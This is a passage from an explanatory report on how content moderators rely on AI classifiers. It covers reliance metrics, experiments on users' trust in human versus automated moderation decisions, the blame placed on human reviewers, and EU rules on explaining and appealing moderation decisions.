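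*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies similar measures to advice from language models and divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. In the example, this ratio is 0.70/0.40, or 1.75. A ratio of 1 would mean the moderator followed right and wrong advice equally often.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Everyone judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with an AI's verdict, and about half also saw which words had influenced the AI. Highlighting these words raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, though the statistical evidence was borderline, while RSR barely changed, from 72% to 69%. Average trust in the AI was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a researcher using only a questionnaire would have concluded that the highlighting made no difference.

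Reporting the two measures separately also helps avoid mistaking greater agreement with the AI for better judgment. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise a combined score for appropriate reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

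### Relying too much, or on the wrong posts

Researchers often count every accepted mistake as overreliance and every rejected correct verdict as underreliance. This method can make moderators seem too trusting even when they side with the classifier less often than it is right. In the example, the classifier was right in 100 of the 150 disagreements, or 67%, and the moderator followed it in only 60%. Yet by this count, the moderator made 50 errors of overreliance and only 30 of underreliance, and would be advised to trust the classifier less. The 50 errors include 30 posts that both got wrong from the start, as well as the 20 on which the moderator switched to the classifier's wrong verdict.

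In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found the same contradiction in published experiments. Teams did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people followed it too little, yet most of the lost accuracy came from accepting its mistakes. The researchers resolve this by defining reliance as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person. They then divide the loss from bad decisions into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

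The example shows how the calculation works:

1. Always following the classifier gives 92% accuracy, which is better than always keeping the first judgment (87%). This is the baseline.
2. Someone who picked the right side in every disagreement would reach 97%. This is the benchmark, and it leaves five percentage points to gain from combining the two.
3. Someone who followed the classifier in 60% of disagreements, as the moderator did, but chose those 90 posts perfectly would reach 96%.
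4. The reliance loss is therefore one point (97 − 96), and the discrimination loss is four points (96 − 92).

Guo and colleagues express these losses as shares of the possible gain, here 20% and 80%. Telling this moderator to trust the classifier more would address only the smaller loss, so they would benefit more from learning which flags tend to be wrong.

The 97% is an upper limit, because good and bad flags may look the same to anyone who doesn't know the right answers. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group. The true benchmark lies between the two, so some of the discrimination loss may be impossible for any moderator to avoid.

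The method can lead to a different explanation of the same results. In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve the results, and the researchers suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues applied the method to the data and found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this hurt their results very little. The main problem was that they followed it on the wrong questions.

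The method can also show that an experiment was a poor test. In an earlier study of fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by adding the people's judgments to the AI's. Lai and Tan measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's verdicts. Zhang and colleagues point out that every display in that study raised acceptance whether the AI was right or wrong, so the increase is poor evidence that people had learned when to trust it.

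### Estimating trust from answers alone

Kong and colleagues also estimated trust from the ChatBench data, in which workers answered questions before and after seeing an answer from GPT-4o or Llama. ChatBench had 643 workers, and the estimate uses 315 who had also said how confident they were in their first answers.

The researchers measured the strength of the worker's evidence by the worker's stated confidence, and the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got that question right in up to 50 attempts. They estimated how much each measure influenced the final answer, then compared the AI's influence with the weight an ideal reasoner would have given it. Workers gave the AI 0.285 of that weight, with a margin of error of about 0.04. A second method gave an estimate of 0.254.

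The weight multiplies the logarithm of the odds. An answer that is 90% likely to be right has odds of 9 to 1. A weight of 0.285 shrinks those odds to about 1.9 to 1, so workers treated such an answer roughly as if it were 65% likely to be right.

The AI still raised workers' accuracy by 21 points. When GPT-4o disagreed with them, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, and it raised the pair's accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. So people can follow an AI often and still rely on it too little when it is much better than they are. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers, probably because they could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, while the rule couldn't.

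Kong and colleagues call this weight "trust", but in Lee and See's terms it describes reliance, since it comes from what the workers did. Workers never saw how often the AI had got a question right, so they may have given its answers little weight because they couldn't tell which were reliable, rather than because they distrusted the AI. They were also crowdworkers answering questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning with models that are now old. The method would transfer to moderation more easily than the measured weight, because it needs only first judgments with confidence ratings, the classifier's assessments, final verdicts and ground truth.

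### A test in a live queue

A platform could collect all of these measurements from its own moderators. In the test, the review tool hides the classifier's verdict until the moderator has judged the post. But if the queue contains only flagged posts, moderators already know the verdict, so the team has to mix in posts classified as permitted to keep the first judgments independent.

The next problem is that RSR depends on posts where the moderator was initially right and the classifier wrong, and these are rare. The example had only 50, so an RSR of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 0.14. Reducing that to 0.05 takes roughly 370 such posts. At the same rate, the moderator would have to judge 7,400 posts in total, which takes 37 hours at 18 seconds each. A team could pool results from several moderators, but the average might hide large differences between them. For example, an average of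 0.60 could mean that half of them score 0.90 and the other half 0.30.

Planting known errors produces these cases faster. The team shows moderators old posts with a wrong recommendation and makes sure the verdicts don't affect anyone's account. Experts have already agreed on the correct answers for these posts. Sekwenz and colleagues also planted errors, varied whether the wrong advice came first or second, and told participants about it afterwards. The planted errors should be mistakes the classifier has made, because absurd ones are easier to notice and would make moderators look more vigilant than they are.

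The team should also state how many errors it planted, since the rate can affect the result. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. That may matter little in a session of 16 reviews, but moderators who work with a classifier every day would notice that it had suddenly got worse. Adding 50 planted errors to the 1,000 posts in the example would lower the classifier's apparent accuracy from 92% to about 88%. Telling moderators that the queue contains some test posts, without saying which, would be more honest than keeping the test secret, though it might make them more careful than usual.

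The team needs experts to establish the ground truth for the posts it did not plant, without seeing the classifier's output or the moderator's verdicts. RAIR and RSR require this only for posts where the moderator and classifier disagreed, because on a yes-or-no question exactly one of them is then right. In the example, that means 150 posts instead of 1,000. Three experts working at a moderator's pace could judge them in a little over two hours, or in less than twelve hours if they spent five times as long on each post. If the team also wants to know how accurate the final verdicts are, the experts have to check a sample of the other 850 posts, since nothing else would reveal the mistakes that the moderator and classifier share.

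Finally, the team has to separate haste from trust. Decision time alone isn't enough, because a moderator may accept a flag in two seconds out of deference or because the post is an obvious threat. The team can learn more by randomly assigning moderators to ordinary shifts or shifts without a speed target, and giving both groups similar planted errors. If moderators follow 40% of the wrong recommendations on ordinary shifts and 20% on the others, haste explains about half of the overreliance. The rest could come from trust or from doubt about their own judgment. Confidence ratings and the question about the next 100 flags would help tell those apart.

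### Objections to the test

Asking for a first judgment may change the behaviour the test is supposed to measure. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered before seeing the advice. The review lists cognitive forcing among the methods that improve reliance, and answering first was one of the forcing steps that Buçinca and colleagues tested. A moderator who has already given a verdict may be more likely to resist wrong advice, but also more likely to keep a wrong answer. Published RSR figures could therefore be too high, and RAIR figures too low, for a platform that shows its recommendation immediately.

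There is little direct evidence on how to measure a moderator's trust in a classifier. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and others in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. One group made a prediction before seeing the AI's, while the other saw the AI's immediately. Fogliato and others found no clear difference in accuracy or error rates between the groups. But Guo and colleagues calculate that the best achievable results differed between them, so similar scores don't necessarily mean that both groups used the AI's predictions equally well.

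A team can avoid the problem by comparing groups instead of individual answers. Suppose 80% of moderators judge a set of posts correctly when they see no recommendation, and 60% of a similar group do so when they see a wrong recommendation before judging. If wrong advice never leads anyone to the right answer, it misled 20 of every 80 moderators who would otherwise have been right. The RSR is therefore 0.75, and no one had to record a first judgment. The disadvantage is that the team learns nothing about any particular moderator.

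Another objection is that moderators don't choose freely. A moderator who must clear a fixed number of posts an hour, or whose manager counts each disagreement with the classifier as an error, may accept flags they don't believe. Participants in experiments face different incentives. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct answer, and Zhang and colleagues paid 5 cents for each correct answer and deducted 2 cents for each mistake. Their results may not apply to moderators who are under pressure to work fast.

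This objection undermines any claim to have measured trust, but the figures for ordinary shifts still show how many wrong recommendations take effect. If moderators reject far more wrong recommendations once the quota is removed, the platform should change the quota before it pays for training. It should also keep individual test results out of performance reviews, because moderators may otherwise override recommendations just to look independent.

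The hardest objection to answer is that RAIR and RSR both require a single correct answer, and experts may not agree on one. Sekwenz and colleagues note that even experts struggle to tell illegal posts from harmful but lawful ones, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the broader point that moral questions may have no single correct answer.

Occasional expert mistakes have little effect on either measure. If the experts are wrong on a random 10% of the 150 disagreements in the example, the measured RAIR falls from 0.70 to 0.68 and the RSR from 0.60 to 0.55, so the moderator looks slightly worse at telling good advice from bad than they are. Mistakes that favour one side are more serious. If the experts and the classifier both misread a reclaimed slur, a moderator who understands it will appear to reject good advice.

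The team could calculate the measures only for posts on which the experts were unanimous, and report how many it left out. This makes the figures more reliable but probably removes many of the hardest posts, so moderators may resist wrong advice less often in real work than the test suggests. For the contested posts, the team can still report how often moderators switch to the classifier's verdict, but it can't tell whether they switch too often.

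## Do users trust a decision more when a person took part?

Moderators can compare the classifier's verdict with their own, but the users who write the posts usually see only the outcome and perhaps a notice of who decided. These users have no recommendation to accept or override, so researchers measure their trust rather than their reliance by asking what they think of a decision, or look at what users do next, such as appealing or posting less.

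In experiments published up to 2022, people mostly rated a decision about the same whether the notice attributed it to a person or an AI. Respondents in newer surveys favour humans more clearly, but those surveys were set up differently. The answer matters to platforms because users report some of the violations that classifiers miss, and Zhu and Song (2025) found that users who thought moderation was fair and transparent took part in it more.

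### Changing the name on the notice

*Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest of the older experiments. In April 2020, 2,870 people in the US, the Netherlands and Portugal saw a post containing profanity or hate speech, then a notice that a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either a platform employee, called John in the American version, or an algorithm called ModerHate.

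The choice of moderator did not significantly affect how fair or legitimate people found the removal, or how much they trusted the moderator. The content of the post mattered far more. On a seven-point scale, Americans rated the removal of hate speech 1.24 points fairer than the removal of profanity.

When the removal notice gave no reason, people rated the algorithm as slightly more transparent than the human moderator (4.90 against 4.66 out of 7). This difference disappeared when the notice gave a specific reason. A link to the platform's guidelines, which many platforms offer instead of a reason, lowered trust and perceived fairness compared with no explanation. Perceived fairness fell mostly when the algorithm had removed the post.

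In *When AI moderates online content*, Molina and Sundar (2022) also tested decisions made by a person and an AI together. They randomly assigned 676 people to 18 versions of a moderation system, one for each combination of three sources (AI, human or both), three levels of transparency and two outcomes (flagged or not flagged). Unitary AI, which sells automated moderation, describes the procedure in its summary, *Human vs. Machine*. Each participant saw one of four posts that might contain hate speech or suicidal thoughts. Some got no explanation, some saw a list of words that pointed to a violation, and some could also suggest words for the list. Participants then rated their trust in the system, their understanding of it and their agreement with the outcome, and answered questions about their views of machines.

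On average, people trusted the AI as much as the human. But those who thought of machines as accurate and objective trusted it more, and those who thought machines couldn't grasp nuance trusted it less. Letting people suggest words gave them a sense of control, which raised their trust. Penn State's *Users trust AI as much as humans for flagging problematic content* reports that participants who suggested words trusted the AI as much as a human editor, but not more. The researchers had assigned the outcome in advance, so the suggestions presumably didn't affect the decision people were rating.

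The evidence for the joint label is weaker. Unitary AI reports that people also trusted the system more when a human and an AI decided together, but the paper's abstract mentions a gain in trust only from feedback.

### Clear and ambiguous posts

Marie Ozanne and colleagues came closer to ordinary use of a social network in *Shall AI moderators be made visible?* (2022). As Newswise reports, they invited nearly 400 people to try a new site for sharing pictures of food. The other users were bots. Participants logged in at least twice a day for two days and came across a harassing comment that a moderator had flagged. The harassment was clear for some participants and ambiguous for others. The notice attributed the flag to an automated system, to other users or to nobody in particular.

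When the harassment was clear, people trusted the AI, other users and the unnamed source about equally. When it was ambiguous, they had more doubts about the AI's decision and about whether the system was accountable, meaning that it acted in the interests of all users. Unitary AI agrees about accountability but doesn't limit the difference in trust to ambiguous cases. It says people trusted the AI less than other users but about as much as the unnamed source, and thought all three equally fair.

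The human moderators in this experiment were fellow users, so the results may not apply to trained staff. Still, the experiment suggests why Gonçalves and colleagues found so little difference. They had tested ten messages in advance and picked the two that people could most easily recognise as profanity and as hate speech, so participants had little reason to wonder whether an algorithm had understood the messages.

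If people want a human mainly for ambiguous posts, a platform can meet that preference by sending its classifier's uncertain cases to moderators, but only if the classifier is uncertain about the same posts as the users. In Yadav's experiment on news comments, the model's confidence identified the comments that divided people no better than chance.

### Agreement with the outcome

People may also judge a decision-maker by the decision it makes. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) studied legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance of someone's authority to decide, in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*. They showed American Facebook users real posts, most chosen because people disagreed about whether to remove them. The 93 participants in the final sample each saw four decisions, one from a paid contractor, one from an algorithm, one from a panel of experts and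 one from a jury of users.

Participants answered five questions about each decision, for a total score with a 20-point range. The expert panel scored 1.8 points higher than the algorithm. The contractor scored 0.8 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether participants agreed with the outcome made a difference of up to 7.4 points.

In a direct comparison of the four, 51% of participants called the algorithm the most impartial, but about a third called it the least trustworthy, almost the same share as for the contractor. According to Unitary AI's summary, people also saw the algorithm as more legitimate with human oversight. Little evidence supports this. Of the 28 people who found the algorithm most trustworthy, only about two made their support conditional on being able to appeal to a human, and about three on other checks.

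Because agreement matters so much, a platform that adds moderators may gain or lose trust because its decisions change. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate 'toxic' online content* describes a study by Aviv Barnoy in which a platform's AI, professional moderators and users applied different thresholds when judging the same comments. If moderators remove more than users would, adding them could make decisions less popular, even if people like the idea of human review.

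### Have language models changed people's minds?

In July and August 2023, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues asked 3,000 Americans who should decide whether online content is harmfully misleading (*Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, 2025). Participants were asked to imagine disagreeing with the decision, since legitimacy matters most when people dislike the result. The table shows estimated ratings on a seven-point scale for three-person panels that don't discuss the case, and for deciders that aren't panels. The panels of ordinary people had not passed any knowledge test.

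| Who decides | Legitimacy rating |
|---|---|
| Experts in the subject | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Politically balanced panel of ordinary people | 3.61 |
| Users of the platform | 3.15 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the social media company | 2.79 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

The algorithm scored only slightly higher than a coin flip, and the head of the company scored no higher than the coin. People seem to care who the person is and how the decision gets made, rather than valuing human involvement for its own sake. A panel of 30 ordinary people scored 4.21, about the same as the three experts. The panel was representative of the country, and its members had passed a test of news knowledge and could discuss the case.

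In a newer survey, reported in *Tackling (misleading) incivility online*, Wiesner (2026) gave 572 Austrian internet users descriptions of how a platform had handled insults or misinformation. The descriptions varied in whether a human or an AI had acted, whether the platform explained the decision, and whether it deleted the content or did something milder, such as adding a warning label. According to Barr's summary, participants again trusted human moderators more than AI overall, though their preferences also depended on their politics and attitudes towards censorship.

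These studies are too different to show whether people have turned against AI moderation since 2020, when Gonçalves and colleagues found no difference in trust. Gonçalves and colleagues showed each person one plainly justified removal by one moderator, while Martel and colleagues asked people to imagine decisions they disagreed with and to compare 20 panels and other deciders. The phrase "a computer algorithm" may also have made people think of a crude filter rather than a language model, even in 2023.

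Martel and colleagues think language models could improve opinions of automated moderation. They cite an experiment in which people trusted AI much more after GPT-4 had argued with them about a conspiracy theory, but arguing with an AI is very different from having one delete your post. None of these studies repeated an earlier one's whole set-up. Martel and colleagues adapted their rating questions from Pan and colleagues, but they asked about decisions in the abstract, whereas the earlier experiment had shown people specific posts. There is therefore no good evidence that familiarity with language models has changed attitudes in either direction. Rerunning the 2020 experiment with the same posts, and a language model in place of ModerHate, would be a fairly cheap way to test this.

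### What users do after a removal

The people in all these experiments were bystanders, who may mind a removal less than the person who wrote the post. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) studied users whose own posts were removed, using 11.8 million removal notices on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They grouped the notices into those from bots, individual moderators and accounts shared by a forum's moderators. They then used each user's later activity to estimate the probability that the user had withdrawn (posted far less), resisted (kept breaking the rules) or complied (done neither).

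Users responded better to the bots than to individual moderators. On average, the estimated probability of withdrawal was 7.2 percentage points lower after a bot's notice, and the probability of compliance was 4.5 points higher. Withdrawal was most common after notices from shared accounts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that users take a bot's notice less personally and that a shared account makes an appeal seem hopeless, but these are guesses, because they didn't ask any users.

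The bots also handled easier cases. More than half of their notices concerned problems with the account, such as being too new to post, compared with about one in six of the notices from individual moderators. Someone with a new account can wait and post again, which counts as complying. The difference between bots and humans persisted within each type of violation, and it was larger for harmful or illegal content than for formatting mistakes. But moderators may have dealt with the more contentious cases of each type.

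The researchers identified bots by their usernames, which show who posted the notice but not necessarily who made the decision. A user who keeps posting within the rules may still think the removal was unfair. So the data give some reason to doubt that a human name on the notice makes users stay on a platform, but they provide little evidence about trust.

### A label without a contribution

Pan and colleagues assigned both the outcomes and the deciders in their experiment at random, and explained this to participants afterwards. This is a good way to isolate the effect of a label. It also means that the expert panel's extra 1.8 points came from its label, since no experts had moderated anything.

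A real platform could benefit in the same way from moderators who never overrule the classifier. In the earlier example of 12,370 flagged posts, careful moderators wrongly removed 997. If they had approved every flag, they would have wrongly removed 9,970. In both cases, the platform could truthfully tell every author that a person had reviewed the post. It could also have told the author of the Argentine poem that two people had reviewed it, although both reviewers were wrong.

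Molina and Sundar wanted to encourage appropriate reliance on AI, but higher trust is appropriate only if the decisions deserve it. In a later article from Penn State, Molina suggests emphasising human involvement to people who distrust AI moderation, and the AI's accuracy to people who think well of it. That might reassure both groups, but neither would learn how often the moderators correct the AI.

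A platform could publish that figure. The careful moderators in the example dismissed 74% of flags, and the ones who approved everything dismissed none. A high dismissal rate doesn't prove that moderators dismissed the right flags, so the platform would also have to publish the results of an expert audit. It is still unclear whether users would trust a decision more after reading such numbers, because these experiments tested labels and explanations.

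Appeals would be a more practical test than another questionnaire, but a low appeal rate is ambiguous because users may either accept the decision or expect the platform to ignore them. To tell these apart, the platform could mention the moderator in a random half of the notices for removals that a moderator had reviewed, and have experts check all the decisions. Suppose each half contains 100 wrongful removals, and 40 authors appeal when the notice doesn't mention the moderator but only 25 when it does. Mentioning the moderator would then have discouraged 15 people from contesting a mistake. If appeals usually succeed, most of those 15 posts would otherwise have been restored.

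## Who answers for a wrong decision?

An appeal can get a post restored, but the post's author may also want to know why it came down, and may have lost readers or customers in the meantime. Accountability for a mistake therefore means that someone can explain the decision, someone can reverse it, and someone bears the losses. Adding a moderator to a classifier makes mistakes easier to reverse and perhaps easier to explain, but it has much less effect on who bears the losses.

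### One removal under two arrangements

Suppose Meta's classifier had given the second image of the Argentine poem a score of 0.97 and removed it without review. An engineer could look up the score, and the staff who set the threshold could say how many mistakes they had been willing to accept, but neither answer would explain why this poem scored so high. A language model could give plausible reasons, but they might have little to do with its verdict. Only the staff who handle appeals could restore the image.

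In the actual case, a moderator removed the post. The moderator could have dismissed the flag, and nobody would have lost anything. They could also have explained the removal. If they had said "I saw one image with two slurs in it," Meta would have learned what was wrong with its review tool. But Meta has such an explanation only if it asks in time or keeps a record, and it couldn't say why two moderators had misjudged the Indigenous artist's post.

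| | Classifier alone | Classifier, then moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Who can explain the removal | Engineers and the staff who set the threshold | The same staff for the flag, and the moderator for the verdict |
| Who can reverse it | Staff who handle appeals | The moderator before it takes effect, then staff who handle appeals |
| Who bears the cost | The author, and sometimes the company | The author, sometimes the company, and possibly the moderator |

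An author whose post is wrongly removed loses the same readers and gets the same strike whether the decision came from a moderator working with a classifier or from full automation. The moderator may also face consequences if a later audit counts the removal against them. The company loses very little unless the case reaches the news or a regulator.

Adding reviewers doesn't always make a decision easier to explain. In a case about a speech in Pakistan's parliament, Meta's systems flagged a video 45 times, and two reviewers then reached opposite verdicts. Policy specialists decided that the video broke no rule, and the Oversight Board agreed. Anyone asking why the video stayed up would have learned little from the two reviewers.

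### What a reviewer adds

One reason to have a human reviewer is fairness to individuals. A classifier applies what it learned from other posts, while a moderator can notice that a post is different and act on that. Moderators also see many flags, so they can spot a pattern of mistakes that no single poster could see. Reddit moderators were able to get Lai and colleagues' toxicity model shut down because they had power over the tool as well as over individual comments. A contractor who reviews posts for a large platform probably has much less say.

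A moderator who is named as the decision-maker may take more care, knowing that somebody could ask for reasons. But this works only if somebody does ask, and if the moderator had a real chance to decide correctly.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human for the failure of a system that person barely controlled. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who built it.

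One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made a serious mistake, but the designers had given them misleading instruments, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

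The way regulators certify autopilots can also shift blame onto the pilot. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the machine is not at fault under the certification rules, so only the pilot is left to blame. A platform does something similar if it tests its classifier and audits its moderators separately, because neither check covers a review screen that leads good moderators to the wrong answer.

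In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking. The local police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and attention turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while prosecutors never charged the company.

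Elish doesn't think the operator always gets the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer and patients sued the manufacturer. The technicians couldn't have known anything was wrong, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced the fault to the software. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operator seems to have had a chance to intervene.

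Moderation fits this description only partly. Users rarely know who reviewed their posts, so the public can't easily blame a particular moderator. When Meta's wrongful restrictions made headlines in 2026, the company blamed its software. Any crumple zone is more likely to be inside the company or its contractor, where a manager can mark a moderator down for a mistake that the review tool made hard to avoid. Elish's argument concerns public perceptions of blame, mostly in the US, and she chose her few cases to illustrate how blame can go to the wrong person, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

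Taking the moderator out would prevent this, but then no one could stop a wrongful removal before it happened. It would be better to assign blame according to who controlled the cause of the mistake. If the platform keeps a copy of what the moderator saw, it can show the same screen to 20 others. If 16 of them make the same mistake, the screen or the rule is probably at fault. If only one does, the moderator may need training. Both reviewers of the poem got it wrong, which already suggested that the screen was at fault.

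### Can people oversee a classifier at all?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and manuals for risk-scoring tools. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

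Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule risk-scoring tools, but often to detain people the tools recommended releasing. Explaining an algorithm's output often doesn't help, and can make people trust wrong advice more.

Green argues that requiring human oversight when it doesn't work makes matters worse, because it reassures the public that a flawed tool is safe. It also lets those in charge take credit for the tool and blame its users. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty face match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

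Green finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then the court's original worry returns. A platform makes a similar mistake if it says its classifier improves moderators' decisions without really influencing them.

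Green's objection is much stronger when a classifier outperforms the moderators, as Meta says its new systems do on average. Green assumes that governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, so reviewers have to check a system more accurate than they are. But platforms often use a classifier because it is fast and cheap, and moderators can improve on one that is wrong about most of its flags, as in the earlier example.

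Green would reply that if an algorithm needs frequent correction, its owner should improve it or stop using it. That makes sense for a tool that influences prison sentences, but a weak classifier that only puts posts in a queue does far less harm, because each post can stay up until someone reads it. Green's argument still rules out treating the presence of a reviewer as proof that the flags are harmless.

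He acknowledges that better training and design could improve oversight, and mentions that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. But he doubts that these measures can fix the problem completely. He proposes that an agency should justify its choice in writing, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and get public approval before adopting an algorithm.

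A platform could easily adopt the part about evidence by publishing its error rates with and without moderators. Public approval is harder to apply to platforms, because a government that can veto a company's speech classifier can also use that power to suppress speech it dislikes. That danger doesn't arise in the same way when an agency seeks approval for its own software.

### When review is more than a formality

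Under guidance that calls for "meaningful" review, reviewers should generally be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Green points out that none of the documents he read defines "meaningful" precisely. In moderation, four conditions are concrete enough to check.

At 18 seconds a post, a moderator who opened all eight images of the poem would have had just over two seconds for each. No single pace suits every post, but a platform can find out whether its normal pace is too fast by running the test described earlier, which compares shifts with and without a speed target.

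**Authority to override.** A moderator's decision to dismiss a classifier's flag should take effect without a supervisor's approval. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval when staff override its algorithm. These requirements may prevent careless overrides, but Beck and colleagues found that people reject fewer wrong answers when rejecting takes extra work. A platform that wants written reasons could ask for them on a random sample of all verdicts, so that agreeing with the classifier isn't easier than overriding it.

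The moderator needs to see the whole post and its thread, and needs permission to use what they see. Meta's guidance discouraged front-line reviewers from inferring what a user meant, so showing the moderator the rest of the poem might not have been enough.

Scoring moderators by how often they agree with the classifier penalizes them for correcting its mistakes. In the earlier queue of 12,370 flagged posts, a perfect moderator would score 19%, while one who confirmed every flag without reading the post would score 100%. Managers can avoid this by scoring moderators against experts who can't see the flag.

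Requiring moderators to override a set share of flags would be a poor substitute for these conditions. Under some European guidance, a decision may count as automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often. But if 99.5% of flags are correct, a careful moderator should dismiss only one in 200. A better test is to plant known errors among the flags and see whether moderators catch them.

### Explanation and appeal under the Digital Services Act

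The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), in the 2022 text published by the Council of the EU, regulates in some detail how platforms explain and reverse moderation decisions. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account must give the user a specific statement of reasons, including the facts it relied on and the law or rule it applied. Where relevant, the platform must also disclose whether software found the post and whether automation played a part in the decision.

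If the poem's author had been in Spain, Meta would have had to disclose that software had flagged the image. That could have helped with an appeal, but Article 17 wouldn't have required Meta to disclose the reason for the mistake, which was that its moderator had seen only one image out of eight.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain about a moderation decision, free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, which allows the correction of false negatives that the post's author would never contest. Platforms must reverse a decision without undue delay if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Small companies are generally exempt.

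Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely" by automated means. This rule applies only to complaints, so a platform may still remove the post automatically at first. It also doesn't clearly require a person to decide every complaint from scratch. A model could draft the decision for a member of staff to approve, which raises the same question about how much that person has to do.

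Users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under Article 21. It normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. It can't force the platform to restore a post, so if the platform refuses, the user would have to go to court to get the removal reversed.

If the user wins, however, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. Suppose losing a dispute costs the platform €100, and one in every thousand users whose content is wrongly removed wins a dispute. The average cost is then 10 cents per wrongful removal. In the earlier example, if moderators cost €20 an hour, human review costs about 14 cents for each wrongful removal it prevents, so a platform that cared only about these costs would skip the review. If one user in 500 won a dispute, the average would be 20 cents and the review would save the platform money.

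Regulators can impose much larger costs. Sekwenz and colleagues note that the biggest platforms face fines of up to 6% of global turnover. The first fine under the DSA was €120 million against X, in part because its blue checkmarks misled users. A fine like that can make a company change its systems, but a person whose post was wrongly removed gets none of the money.

### When does a score count as the decision?

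Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends, but according to official guidance that Green quotes, human involvement must be more than "a token gesture".

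In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to a credit score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a woman, and the bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman might have had no one to ask for an explanation, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say it hadn't made the decision.

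The same reasoning could apply to a moderation score if moderators approve almost every flag without real scrutiny. But the ruling concerned credit, and a high approval rate may mean the flags are accurate. The effect on the user must also be significant. Losing a business account with a million followers would be far more likely to count as significant than having one joke removed.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to clarify when solely automated decisions are lawful. The new wording would not settle how much a moderator has to do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

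Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Awareness may not be enough, since the training in Skitka's experiment reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly doesn't apply to content moderation. It covers only high-risk systems, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and policing but not moderating posts. The list does include software that monitors and evaluates workers, so a tool that rates moderators' performance could fall under Article 14 even though the classifier they work with does not.

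The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses on that list. The delay makes little difference to moderators' work with classifiers, which depends much more on the DSA.

### What platforms disclose

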